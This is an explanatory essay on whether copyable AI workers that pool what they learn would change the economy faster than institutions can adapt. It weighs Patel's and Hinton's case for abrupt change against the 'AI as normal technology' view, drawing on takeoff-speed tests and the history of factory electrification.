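# Would AI workers that can be copied and share what they learn change the economy faster than institutions can adapt?

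## What the question asks

An AI worker is one running copy of an artificial intelligence system that does tasks a person would otherwise do for pay. Companies already use such systems to write software and deal with customers. Most of the argument is about future systems that could do nearly all the cognitive work employers now pay people for. Researchers call this level of ability artificial general intelligence (AGI).

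AI workers differ from human ones in some ways that have little to do with intelligence. A company can run many AI workers from one trained model, they can work through the night, and what one learns may become available to all the others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, some economists expect new jobs to offset the lost ones, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

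The speed of such a change is separate from its size. A country can lose most of its farm jobs over a century and absorb much of the loss as farmers retire and their children take up other trades. If the same share of jobs disappeared in five years, the loss would fall on people in mid-career, and on colleges and unemployment insurance schemes that had planned for gradual losses.

### Models, weights and copies

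Today's AI systems use deep learning, a method in which software learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Data flows through layers of simple connected units, and when the output is wrong, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections. Those strengths are the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that holds what the model has learned. The first large stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Further training tunes the model for particular kinds of work.

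Using the finished model, rather than training it, is called inference. Chips run a user's request through the weights to produce an answer, and the computing power this takes is called inference compute. A copy is a separate running process that uses the same weights as other copies. Starting another copy takes more chips and electricity but no more training, because a computer can duplicate the weights like any other file. Each new human surgeon, by contrast, has to go through medical school.

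The research institute Epoch AI builds this difference into *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how automation might affect the world economy. In it, training is a fixed cost that produces a "non-rival" good, meaning that one user's use of the weights leaves no less of them for anyone else. Inference is a variable cost, which returns with every task. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* gives a sense of the proportions: a frontier model may need tens of thousands of graphics processors for its training, and each running instance only a few dozen. The same article writes output as

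output = g(T) × I

where T is the compute that went into training, I is the inference compute, and g(T) is how much a model with that training produces per unit of inference compute. Doubling I means twice as many copies and, on this formula, twice the output. That leaves out any effect on prices, and it supposes that the millionth copy finds work as useful as the first one did. Epoch AI counts this linear scaling among the unrealistic assumptions of its own toy economy.

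Copying a model therefore costs much less than training one, but the copies still need chips to run on. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a model can later run "millions" of copies of it. If each task comes to need a hundred times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks.

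A model on its own also does less than an AI worker would have to, so developers surround it with software that lets it browse, use a computer and keep notes. A system that pursues a goal with such tools is an AI agent. Notes matter because the weights of a deployed model ordinarily don't change after training, so a copy that has spent a month on a company's accounts ends the month with the same weights it started with. Developers can update the weights with further training, or they can connect the model to an outside database. Continual learning is the ability of a model to keep improving from experience after deployment. Pooled learning combines what separate copies learn at work so that every copy can use it. A shared knowledge base is any store that all the copies draw on for this purpose, whether common weights, a common memory of documents or both.

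### One director, many copies, or a common store

Descriptions of an economy of AI workers often slide between three arrangements.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a single AI system running all of Google. This "mega-Sundar", an AI counterpart of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sends out specialised copies of itself, absorbs what they learn and sets strategy centrally. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

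Many copies of one model can work without central coordination. A thousand law firms could rent copies of the same model, and some of those copies would draft arguments against each other. The copies would have the same skills and quite possibly the same blind spots, but no common purpose. Lessons from one case would not reach the copy working on the next unless somebody built a channel between them.

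AI systems that share a common store can differ from one another. Models from several developers read and write the same documents, records or code, much as scientists who have never met use the same journals. Learning can then pass between systems with quite different weights, but only as far as someone can write it down and the next system can use it.

Mega-Sundar combines all of these, which is probably why they are easy to confuse, but they don't have to go together. Copies with identical weights need not be under common direction, and a central planner could direct a mixture of models and people. The differences also affect how fast improvements spread. When a developer improves the weights of a widely used model, every customer can have the better worker as soon as the new version is running, whereas a new entry in a common store helps only the systems that look it up.

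### Work, firms and institutions

Labour substitution is the replacement of paid human work by AI workers in a task or a job. Tasks and jobs need separate treatment because most jobs are bundles of tasks, and an employer may give some of them to AI while a person keeps the rest. *GATE* also separates the share of tasks that AI can do from the number of AI workers available to do them. More training compute mainly raises the share of tasks, while more inference compute mainly raises the number of workers, although longer "thinking" on a hard problem can also let AI do a few more tasks. The simulation covers only the two extremes for displaced workers, in which they either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force for good.

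An AI system may be able to do a task without any office using it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households, together with the changes in practice it requires. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) give firms a critical role in adoption and diffusion even under the generous assumption of a "datacenter full of geniuses" in every field.

A bottleneck is an input or task that stays scarce and so limits output however abundant everything else becomes. If AI workers could draft any number of lawsuits overnight but only human judges could hear them, the number of finished cases would depend on the judges. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input or task can replace another. When it is above 1, more of the abundant input can largely make up for a shortage of the scarce one, but when it is below 1, the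 scarce input limits output and adding more of the abundant one helps less and less. Human labour may be the main bottleneck in today's economy. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes it as probably the only key input that, unlike machines and buildings, cannot readily grow in step with output. AI workers would loosen that limit, and much of the dispute is about whether another bottleneck would soon limit growth instead.

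Institutions are the laws, agencies, schools, insurance schemes, contracts and working practices through which people respond to economic change. They extend far beyond government and include, for example, a professional body's rules on who may sign an audit and a firm's habit of training juniors on routine work.

### Two clocks

In these terms, "faster than institutions can adapt" means that a large share of some body of work passes from people to AI workers in less time than a given institution needs to notice the change, decide what to do and put the decision into practice. The answer can differ from one institution to the next. A firm may rewrite its contracts in months, while a new school curriculum takes years to produce its first graduates.

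A made-up example shows how much depends on when an institution starts to respond. Suppose AI workers do 1 per cent of the tasks in an occupation and their share doubles every year, to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 per cent. If an agency needs four years to set up a programme and starts at 1 per cent, the programme opens when the share is 16 per cent. If the agency waits until 8 per cent because smaller figures look like noise, the share reaches 64 per cent a year before the programme opens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early risk adopting measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

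Economists usually measure how fast a whole economy changes by the growth of its output. Because a steady percentage is hard to picture, they convert it into a doubling time. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles after T years when (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking logarithms gives T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which is close to 0.7/g for small g. The doubling time in years is therefore about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. The table in eCampusOntario's *The Rule of 70* gives 23 years for growth of 3 per cent. Macmillan's *Growth Rates* reports that American output per person grew by an average of 1.9 per cent a year from 1900 to 2013. At that rate it doubled roughly every 37 years, and it ended the period more than eight times as high.

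At 30 per cent the rule gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, but the exact figure is 2.6 because the rule is less accurate at high rates. Over a five-year parliament, annual growth of 3 per cent raises output by about 16 per cent, whereas 30 per cent multiplies it by 3.7. Economists who study AI call growth "explosive" when it is about ten times today's rate, or roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) sets the threshold at 30 per cent and measures growth against the highest output of any earlier year, so that a recovery from a crash does not count.

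### When a change counts as discontinuous

For institutions, a change is "discontinuous" in the sense that matters if it breaks from the previous trend, is large, and is complete before they can respond. Such a change need not appear as a vertical step on a graph, and each month's figures can still follow smoothly from the previous month's.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) offered a test of the speed of AI "takeoff" that does not depend on a sudden jump. During takeoff, AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling. He expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a powerful technology is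 easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and it will already transform a good deal.

"Slow" is relative here, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the 3 per cent in the earlier example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" only for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, and called those lasting months or years "moderate", according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). The paper also applies the test to estimates of past world output. The Industrial Revolution counts as gradual, and the only two apparent failures came before 3,000 BC, where the records are sparse.

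A gradual change can still feel abrupt to the people living through it. The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is the sum of the two. It also assumes that AI output triples every year. The following calculation holds human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year | AI share of output |
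|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% | 10% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% | 75% |

Output first doubles within a single year in year 5. It nearly doubles over the four years before that, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the economy passes the test. Yet growth still looks normal at the end of year 1, and three years later AI produces half of all output. Passing the test means that output statistics give some warning, but the warning may be too short for a legislature or a school system to use.

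Output is also an unreliable sign of what is happening to jobs. If a firm replaces its clerks with AI workers that cost the same and are equally productive, the clerks lose their jobs but output stays the same. Another firm might use AI workers for research that nobody had been doing, which would raise output without any dismissals. The speed of labour substitution therefore needs to be measured separately from the speed of growth.

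### Three positions

Some writers expect an abrupt change, because a developer can copy a capable worker as fast as the available chips allow, and what each copy learns can be shared with the rest. Others think human organisations will determine how fast the economy changes, however good the systems become, because firms have to rearrange their work before they gain much from them. Another objection is that scarce energy, land and equipment, and tasks that still need a person, could limit growth even if AI workers were plentiful. Erdil and Besiroglu examine this objection at length and do not find it decisive, but they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

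The disagreement is partly about the technology. If each AI worker needs a great deal of inference compute, a shortage of chips will limit the number of copies and make abrupt change less likely. If copies cannot pool what they learn, or coordinate badly in large groups, firms will still need people to train and manage them, and the pace of change will depend on how fast firms can reorganise. It also matters whether the work goes to one system or many, since a single widely used model could bring an improvement or a fault to all the workplaces that use it at once. The rest of the disagreement is about whether jobs, output and adoption so far show a break from the old trend, and how quickly institutions can act once they see one.

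## The case that copying and pooled learning make the change abrupt

The case for an abrupt change starts from a difference between brains and computers. What a person has learned depends on the wiring of one brain, and it dies with them unless they teach it to somebody else. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who did much of the early work on deep learning, contrasts this with digital computing, in which exactly the same model can run on many machines. He argues that digital machines use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but in return the knowledge in a model outlives any one machine, and copies of the model can share what they learn.

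### Averaging what the copies learn

Thousands of copies begin with identical weights, and each one processes a different set of data. For every weight, the training software works out what change would have improved that copy's answers. The computers then average the proposed changes and apply the average to all the copies. If a weight has the value w and copy number i proposes the change Δi, then after the exchange every one of the n copies has

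new w = w + (Δ1 + Δ2 + … + Δn) / n

Suppose two copies of an AI each have a weight set at 0.50. Training on one copy's data would raise it by 0.04 and training on the other's by 0.02, so they average the two changes and both move to 0.53. The weight in each copy now partly reflects data that only the other copy processed. People can't do this, because no connection in one brain corresponds exactly to a connection in another. A student has to learn from what the teacher says and does, which Hinton compares to training one machine to mimic another's outputs.

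In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that AI copies with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they share what they have learned. He puts human speech at about 100 bits a sentence, according to a viewer's notes on one of his lectures, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*. At ten seconds a sentence, a person talking day and night would need more than 3,000 years to convey a trillion bits.

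These figures measure how much a channel can carry, not how much anyone learns through it. Many of the trillion changes may be tiny or redundant, and one well-chosen sentence can save a listener months of work. As a working example, Hinton points to chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini, which he says can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He credits this kind of averaging for their breadth. But developers do the averaging while they train a model, and the economic argument requires copies to keep learning from one another after they start work.

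### Patel's automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the essay that introduced mega-Sundar, Dwarkesh Patel works out what a company could do if all its workers and managers were AI systems with human-level ability. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He is 25 per cent confident in the picture as a whole, and some of its steps are much more speculative than others.

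Copying is the least speculative step. Firms today struggle to hire and train good people, and Patel asks what would happen if Google had a million AI engineers with the skill and judgement of its best. A firm could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and put the copies to work on a thousand projects. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. Patel thinks this would end the principal–agent problem inside the firm, in which employees pursue aims other than the owner's. He expects the same problem to get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

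The next step is merging, which combines what the copies have learned. Patel compares this to Tesla's self-driving software, which can learn from the driving records of millions of drivers. He suggests that copies could average their weight changes, write summaries, pass each other their internal representations without turning them into words, or edit particular weights to insert a particular lesson. Human organisations have nothing comparable, and he suggests that top achievers in many fields are getting older because it takes longer to learn what is already known. He predicts almost no miscommunication between copies, but concedes in a footnote that models may do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols, which would force them to compress their information into an insight.

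Patel writes that once one outstanding engineer exists as a model, another copy costs "pennies", and the money goes to roles that benefit from extra thinking. He imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on inference for its AI chief executive, which could simulate a regulator's response to a takeover or compare a thousand alternative strategies. The "pennies" don't include the cost of running the copy. Patel has since argued, in a passage quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that a chip able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year.

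The firm would also distil its central model by training a smaller or more specialised model to reproduce part of what the large one can do. A distilled data-centre operator might have a deep understanding of every component in the building. Patel expects these workers to differ more in their skills than in their general knowledge, because facts take up so little of a model's capacity. He points out that a model with 7 billion weights already holds more knowledge of both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert, and that this is less than 1 per cent of the trillion or more weights a human-level model might have.

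Finally, an automated firm could evolve by copying a department that worked, changing the copy and keeping whichever version did better. Patel takes this idea from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why outstanding companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy, so a company's culture and know-how are hard to reproduce even inside the company. Patel still expects the results to be tested in the market, and he leaves open how large such firms would grow.

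If he is right, slow change at existing companies protects their employees less than it seems to. A bank that takes ten years to reorganise around AI may have to compete with a new bank staffed by AI from the start.

### Slow adoption as a sign of missing ability

Patel (2025) wrote in June that large American companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it was hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of them, not because managers were too conservative. Many people attribute AI's limited economic effect so far to the decades that new technologies have usually taken to spread, but he thinks they are making excuses for the technology. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for his podcast.

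Patel (2025) is blunter in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He argues that companies take on new workers all the time, and that an AI worker with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and absorb the skills of the AI workers already there. Hiring a person is also risky, because a bad hire is costly and employers cannot easily tell good candidates from bad ones in advance, a problem economists call a "lemons market". An employer that has tested one AI worker can start another copy and know what it is getting.

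Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel argues that if AI systems could do the same work, firms would be willing to spend trillions on them. AI companies' revenue is nowhere near that, so he concludes that the systems lack something important.

Patel thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner he describes, a biologist talked about looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that a human assistant can learn how one laboratory prepares its slides without anyone building a training programme. The next laboratory prepares them differently, he argues, and most jobs involve many such details that change from day to day.

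Much of this argument relies on a comparison between AGI and immigrants by the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. In a passage that Patel quotes, Byrnes asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and answers that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) defines AGI as a system that can found and run companies, carry out research, and learn new skills by itself, including how to operate unfamiliar robots after very little practice. He says that no such system exists yet. If one did, an employer would not need engineers to adapt it to each workplace, because it would adapt itself.

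A comment under the essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* traces the disagreement to which past cases forecasters compare AI with. Those who compare it with earlier new technologies will expect it to spread over decades, while those who compare it with educated newcomers looking for work will expect something much faster. The essay takes the first view and guesses that AI will take decades to spread, because farming took thousands of years and industry took centuries.

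The immigrant comparison is persuasive about how quickly one capable worker can become useful. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a firm could replace a whole department, because an immigrant usually joins colleagues who already know how the firm works and who take responsibility for the newcomer's mistakes. The low revenue of AI companies is also inconclusive, because cautious organisations would keep it low just as incapable models would. Programming is better evidence for Patel. He treats it as the exception, a field in which firms already get a lot of value from AI, and it suggests that firms can adopt a system when it is good enough. But programmers change their tools more readily than most people, and they can often test the work by running it.

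### The hive mind

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in conversation with Patel, suggested what would happen if AI workers could learn on the job. Agents would do different jobs, learn as they worked, and return what they had learned to a central "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches by distillation. In the December essay, Patel adds that each agent might consist of a common core of reasoning ability plus the knowledge and skills for its particular job.

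The central model in this scheme gathers what the agents learn and passes it back to them, but it doesn't have to direct them, so they could work for rival employers. Hinton's copies pool what they learn from data that developers chose, whereas Millidge's agents would pool what they learn from paid work, including from mistakes that nobody had thought to put in a training set.

Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, doubts that AI workers could share what they learn just as well through a common store of documents, though this might be simpler than updating their weights. He imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each has one session with the instrument and leaves notes for the next. However long the line grows, no set of notes will let a beginner play well at the first attempt. He argues that some skills have to go into the brain, which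 for an AI worker means the weights.

Patel expects developers eventually to update their main model every day from millions of sessions of work, which would give them a reason to release models sooner. He says Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. In a market where models learn mainly from use, a developer that waited that long would lose four months of experience. He also expects developers to subsidise customers who let the models train on their sessions, and perhaps to refuse the best models to those who don't. He concedes that combining many separately updated sets of weights is harder than updating one customer's, but he thinks developers will solve that too.

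The agents may not need to learn as efficiently as people. A reader replying to Patel proposes judging the copies as a group, which could decide that a skill mattered, build exercises to practise it and retrain the model on the results. The group might need a thousand times as much experience as a person and still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. If a person masters a skill in a year and the AI system needs a thousand years of practice, twenty thousand copies working at human speed would collect that much in about 18 days. This assumes that the copies can practise side by side and combine the results without loss. The reader points out that this fails for a skill such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars.

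### Where the suddenness would come from

Several different mechanisms are at work in these arguments, and not all of them depend on AGI or on a hive mind.

Model upgrades already reach many employers at once, while a human profession improves slowly because better training comes in with new graduates. If careers last 40 years, half of practicing lawyers will still have the old training 20 years after law schools change their courses.

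A small improvement in a model can matter a great deal if the work has many steps. Suppose an office task takes 20 steps and one error spoils it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the task correctly in 36 per cent of cases (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times), which is too unreliable for most employers. At 99 per cent a step, it succeeds in 82 per cent of cases, and work that people had done themselves might then need a person only to check the results. Every firm that rents the model would have to decide at about the same time whether to make that change.

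The effect is strongest where firms have already connected AI systems to their records and tools, because they then have little to do beyond switching versions. A long and apparently harmless period of adoption could therefore make a fast change possible later. This would not require AGI, since it could happen in insurance claims or bookkeeping while AI systems remained poor at most other work.

Training costs produce a different kind of jump. If it costs F to train a model for an occupation and c to run each copy, then n copies cost F/n + c each. A training cost of $100 million adds $100,000 to the cost of each copy if there are a thousand copies, and $100 if there are a million. A developer may have no reason to train a model for a trade with few customers, but once it has paid for the training, it has a strong incentive to offer the model to the whole trade.

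Sharing training costs doesn't depend on AGI either. Patel describes how developers already pay specialist companies to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in a spreadsheet. The expense is harder to justify for knowledge that only one employer needs, such as how a single laboratory prepares its slides, because there are no other customers to share it. AI workers could therefore take over standard skills in large blocks while people kept the local ones, until a model could learn local skills for itself.

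When AI workers learn on the job, each job they complete helps them do the next one better. A thousand AI workers that pool what they learn would gain a thousand years of experience in one year. That would improve the service and attract more customers, whose work would provide still more experience. This feedback loop requires continual learning and a way to pool the results, but it doesn't require artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly everything. Self-driving software, for example, can learn from a large fleet of cars without being able to do legal work. With AGI, the same loop would run in most kinds of office work at once, and lessons from one occupation might help in another.

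The mechanism in the immigrant comparison does depend on AGI, or something close to it. An AI worker can join any firm without preparation only if it can read the firm's records, notice what they leave out and learn the rest on the job. Patel's fully automated firm needs even more capable AI workers, because it has no people to handle what they cannot.

### Slow first, explosive later

Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a group it calls "the alarmed", who believe that AI systems will soon do white-collar work in its full depth and breadth. They can point to tests built from realistic work, such as OpenAI's GDPval. OpenAI's economists created the test's 1,320 tasks by looking for the most time-consuming work in 44 occupations that contribute heavily to American output.

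Patel has done as much as anyone to describe the abrupt change, but he does not belong to this group. He calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He thinks models are becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. By 2030 he expects significant progress on continual learning and AI revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but not the automation of all knowledge work. He expects actual AGI, which he pictures as billions of humanlike minds that can copy and merge what they learn, within the next decade or two.

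He expects a slow start partly because he doesn't think continual learning will arrive all at once. He compares it with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the user's request. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how useful that could be, and developers have been improving it ever since. He likewise expects early, limited versions of continual learning soon, which rivals will copy quickly, but he thinks it will take another five to ten years for models to learn on the job as well as people do. He also expects diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to come across much that the others have missed.

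He expects the later stage to be explosive because, in much knowledge work, a few exceptional people produce a large part of the value, whereas all copies of a given model are about equally capable. A model that matches the median worker will therefore produce less than the average value per worker. Once a model matches the best workers, every copy does, and firms can have as many exceptional workers as they can afford to run. Progress would look steady when measured against the typical worker, but most of the economic effect would come near the end.

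People who accept the rest of the argument still disagree about how long the slow stage will last. In August 2025 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seems, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026 Patel was still writing about continual learning as something to come. The reader who proposed judging the copies as a group also expects AI to shorten the last stage, and suggests that the last 5 to 15 years of work on continual learning could take 1 to 3 if AI systems take over the programming in AI research and help to analyse the experiments.

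## The case that human organisations set the pace

Dwarkesh Patel thinks slow diffusion is an excuse for weak models, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect diffusion to stay slow even if models become very good. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that it will transform economies over decades.

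*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes a surge of interest in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, and presents this as strange. It argues that a weak new model doesn't support the essay's view and a breakthrough wouldn't refute it, because the delays the essay describes lie outside the models.

### Four stages

Steve Newman goes through the essay's argument step by step in *Lab vs. Life*. Invention yields new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption begins when people and firms choose to use a product. In the last stage, they change their processes, organisations, laws and norms to suit it. Newman calls this stage diffusion. Narayanan also calls it adaptation, which is clearer because diffusion usually includes adoption. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*,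 give an example, a measure and specific speed limits for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and the "last mile" between a model and a usable product |
| Adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
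| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A high benchmark score is evidence only about the first stage. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. The essay argues that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. Programming has since become a difficult case for this argument. The essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, reports that some companies now write very little code by hand.

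Copying particularly speeds up the step that the guide calls deployment, because a developer can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people at once. But almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. Kapoor and Narayanan think instant deployment has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels much faster. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while computers became cheaper, whereas people who hear about a new AI tool today have to decide straight away whether to use it.

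The later stages also hold back the earlier ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed three hours of practice against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each version had to collect data on real roads for the next. Narayanan argues that AI has now learned what it can from the internet and has to learn by doing. If he is right, the hive mind that Patel describes would start slowly, because copies can pool only the experience they have had, and somebody has to give them the work first. The argument is much less reassuring about what happens after that, since a large fleet of AI workers already in offices would gather experience quickly.

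### Where mistakes are costly

According to the essay, delays will be longest in work where an error can kill or ruin someone. Epic, which supplies software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such failures are hard to foresee because nobody can test a complex model in every situation where it will be used. Many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools instead of deep learning, according to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the argument.

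Some knowledge also has to come from experiments on people, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy. More copies of an AI worker can design more experiments, but patients still take months to recover or relapse. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that societies will, or should, allow a rapid increase in such experiments for the sake of AI development.

One job can contain both risky and harmless tasks. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, but that includes software that transcribes dictated notes. In 2024, about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from going further. These safeguards protect a surgeon's job much better than a medical typist's. A great deal of office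 work is like the typist's, in that mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. But Narayanan points to projections that the profession will grow for decades. He doesn't think any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI explains the projected growth, and he suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

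### How factories took up electricity

The model case for the last stage is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shafts, so owners stacked them on several floors. If a shaft broke, every machine it drove stopped.

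The first factories to use electricity mostly kept this arrangement. Owners replaced the steam engine with electric motors, but each motor still drove a group of machines through shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but Narayanan says in a conversation published by O'Reilly that early electrification brought no great advantage.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then put machines in the order the work passed between them. They could build lighter, single-storey factories because no shafts hung from the ceiling, and they could repair or rearrange one part of the plant while the rest kept running.

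All this took about forty years. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not pass half until around 1920. The surge in manufacturing productivity came in the decade that followed. David explains the delay partly by the fact that it made no financial sense to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked, and partly by the need for architects and engineers to learn how to design the new kind of plant.

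If an insurer gives every claims clerk a chatbot, the clerks write letters faster, but each claim still waits in the same queue for the same signature. The insurer is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. To gain more, it would have to decide which claims need a signature.

The comparison is a weaker guide to how many years this should take. A brick factory lasts for decades, whereas a company can replace its software and procedures much sooner. AI could also help with the redesign, which an electric motor could not. *AI is Not Normal Technology* proposes social media, search engines and smartphones as closer comparisons, all of which spread within years. But their rapid growth shows how soon people started to use a product. David was measuring the slower process of changing how people worked.

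### A million copies at the office door

Suppose an insurer can rent as many AI claims handlers as it likes. Before they start work, the company has to decide which records they can open, and some of those records contain medical histories. Patel's newcomer reads everything in the firm, but security staff follow the principle of "least privilege", which gives each worker only the access needed for the task. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend it for AI systems too. The AI workers may also need to know things that experienced staff have never written down.

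Then somebody has to accept the work. If a thousand copies each settle 200 claims a day, they make 200,000 decisions. If one person can check 100 a day, checking them all takes 2,000 people, while checking 2 per cent takes 40. The number of human jobs therefore depends heavily on how far the insurer, its regulator and the courts trust the system. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect people to approve every decision, because they think reviewers would either approve claims without properly checking them or make the firm too slow to compete. They prefer audits, continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Each of these needs a rule about who may switch the system off and who pays if it wrongly refuses a claim.

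Copying makes some of this easier because one careful test covers every copy. The copies also build a track record quickly, although lawsuits over bad decisions may take a year or more to arrive.

Daily learning would undo part of that advantage. If developers update their main models every day, as Patel expects, a hospital that approved Monday's model would be using a different one on Tuesday. Either the hospital would have to keep retesting, or regulators would need a way to approve the updating process itself. The daily learning that makes AI workers improve fastest could therefore keep them out of the most cautious workplaces.

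The essay predicts that human jobs will increasingly consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In its account, Google disclosed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long but didn't say how many attempts it had taken, so outsiders can't tell how much human work the $900 figure leaves out. The researchers did accept that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

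Speeding up one task may also do little to speed up the work as a whole. The guide argues that earlier software has already captured many of the easy gains in office work, and that regulation and other outside constraints keep the remaining bottlenecks in place. It also argues that competition can absorb the gains in law. If both sides in a dispute can produce ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read and neither side is obviously better off.

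### Farrell and Shalizi on bureaucracy

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi call AI a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relationships between people. Markets and bureaucracies are older examples. All three reduce a complicated world to summaries that people can act on, such as a price, a census category or a language model's representation of human writing, and every summary leaves something out.

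The details a grading system leaves out can decide who gains from it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poor batches to lift them into a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

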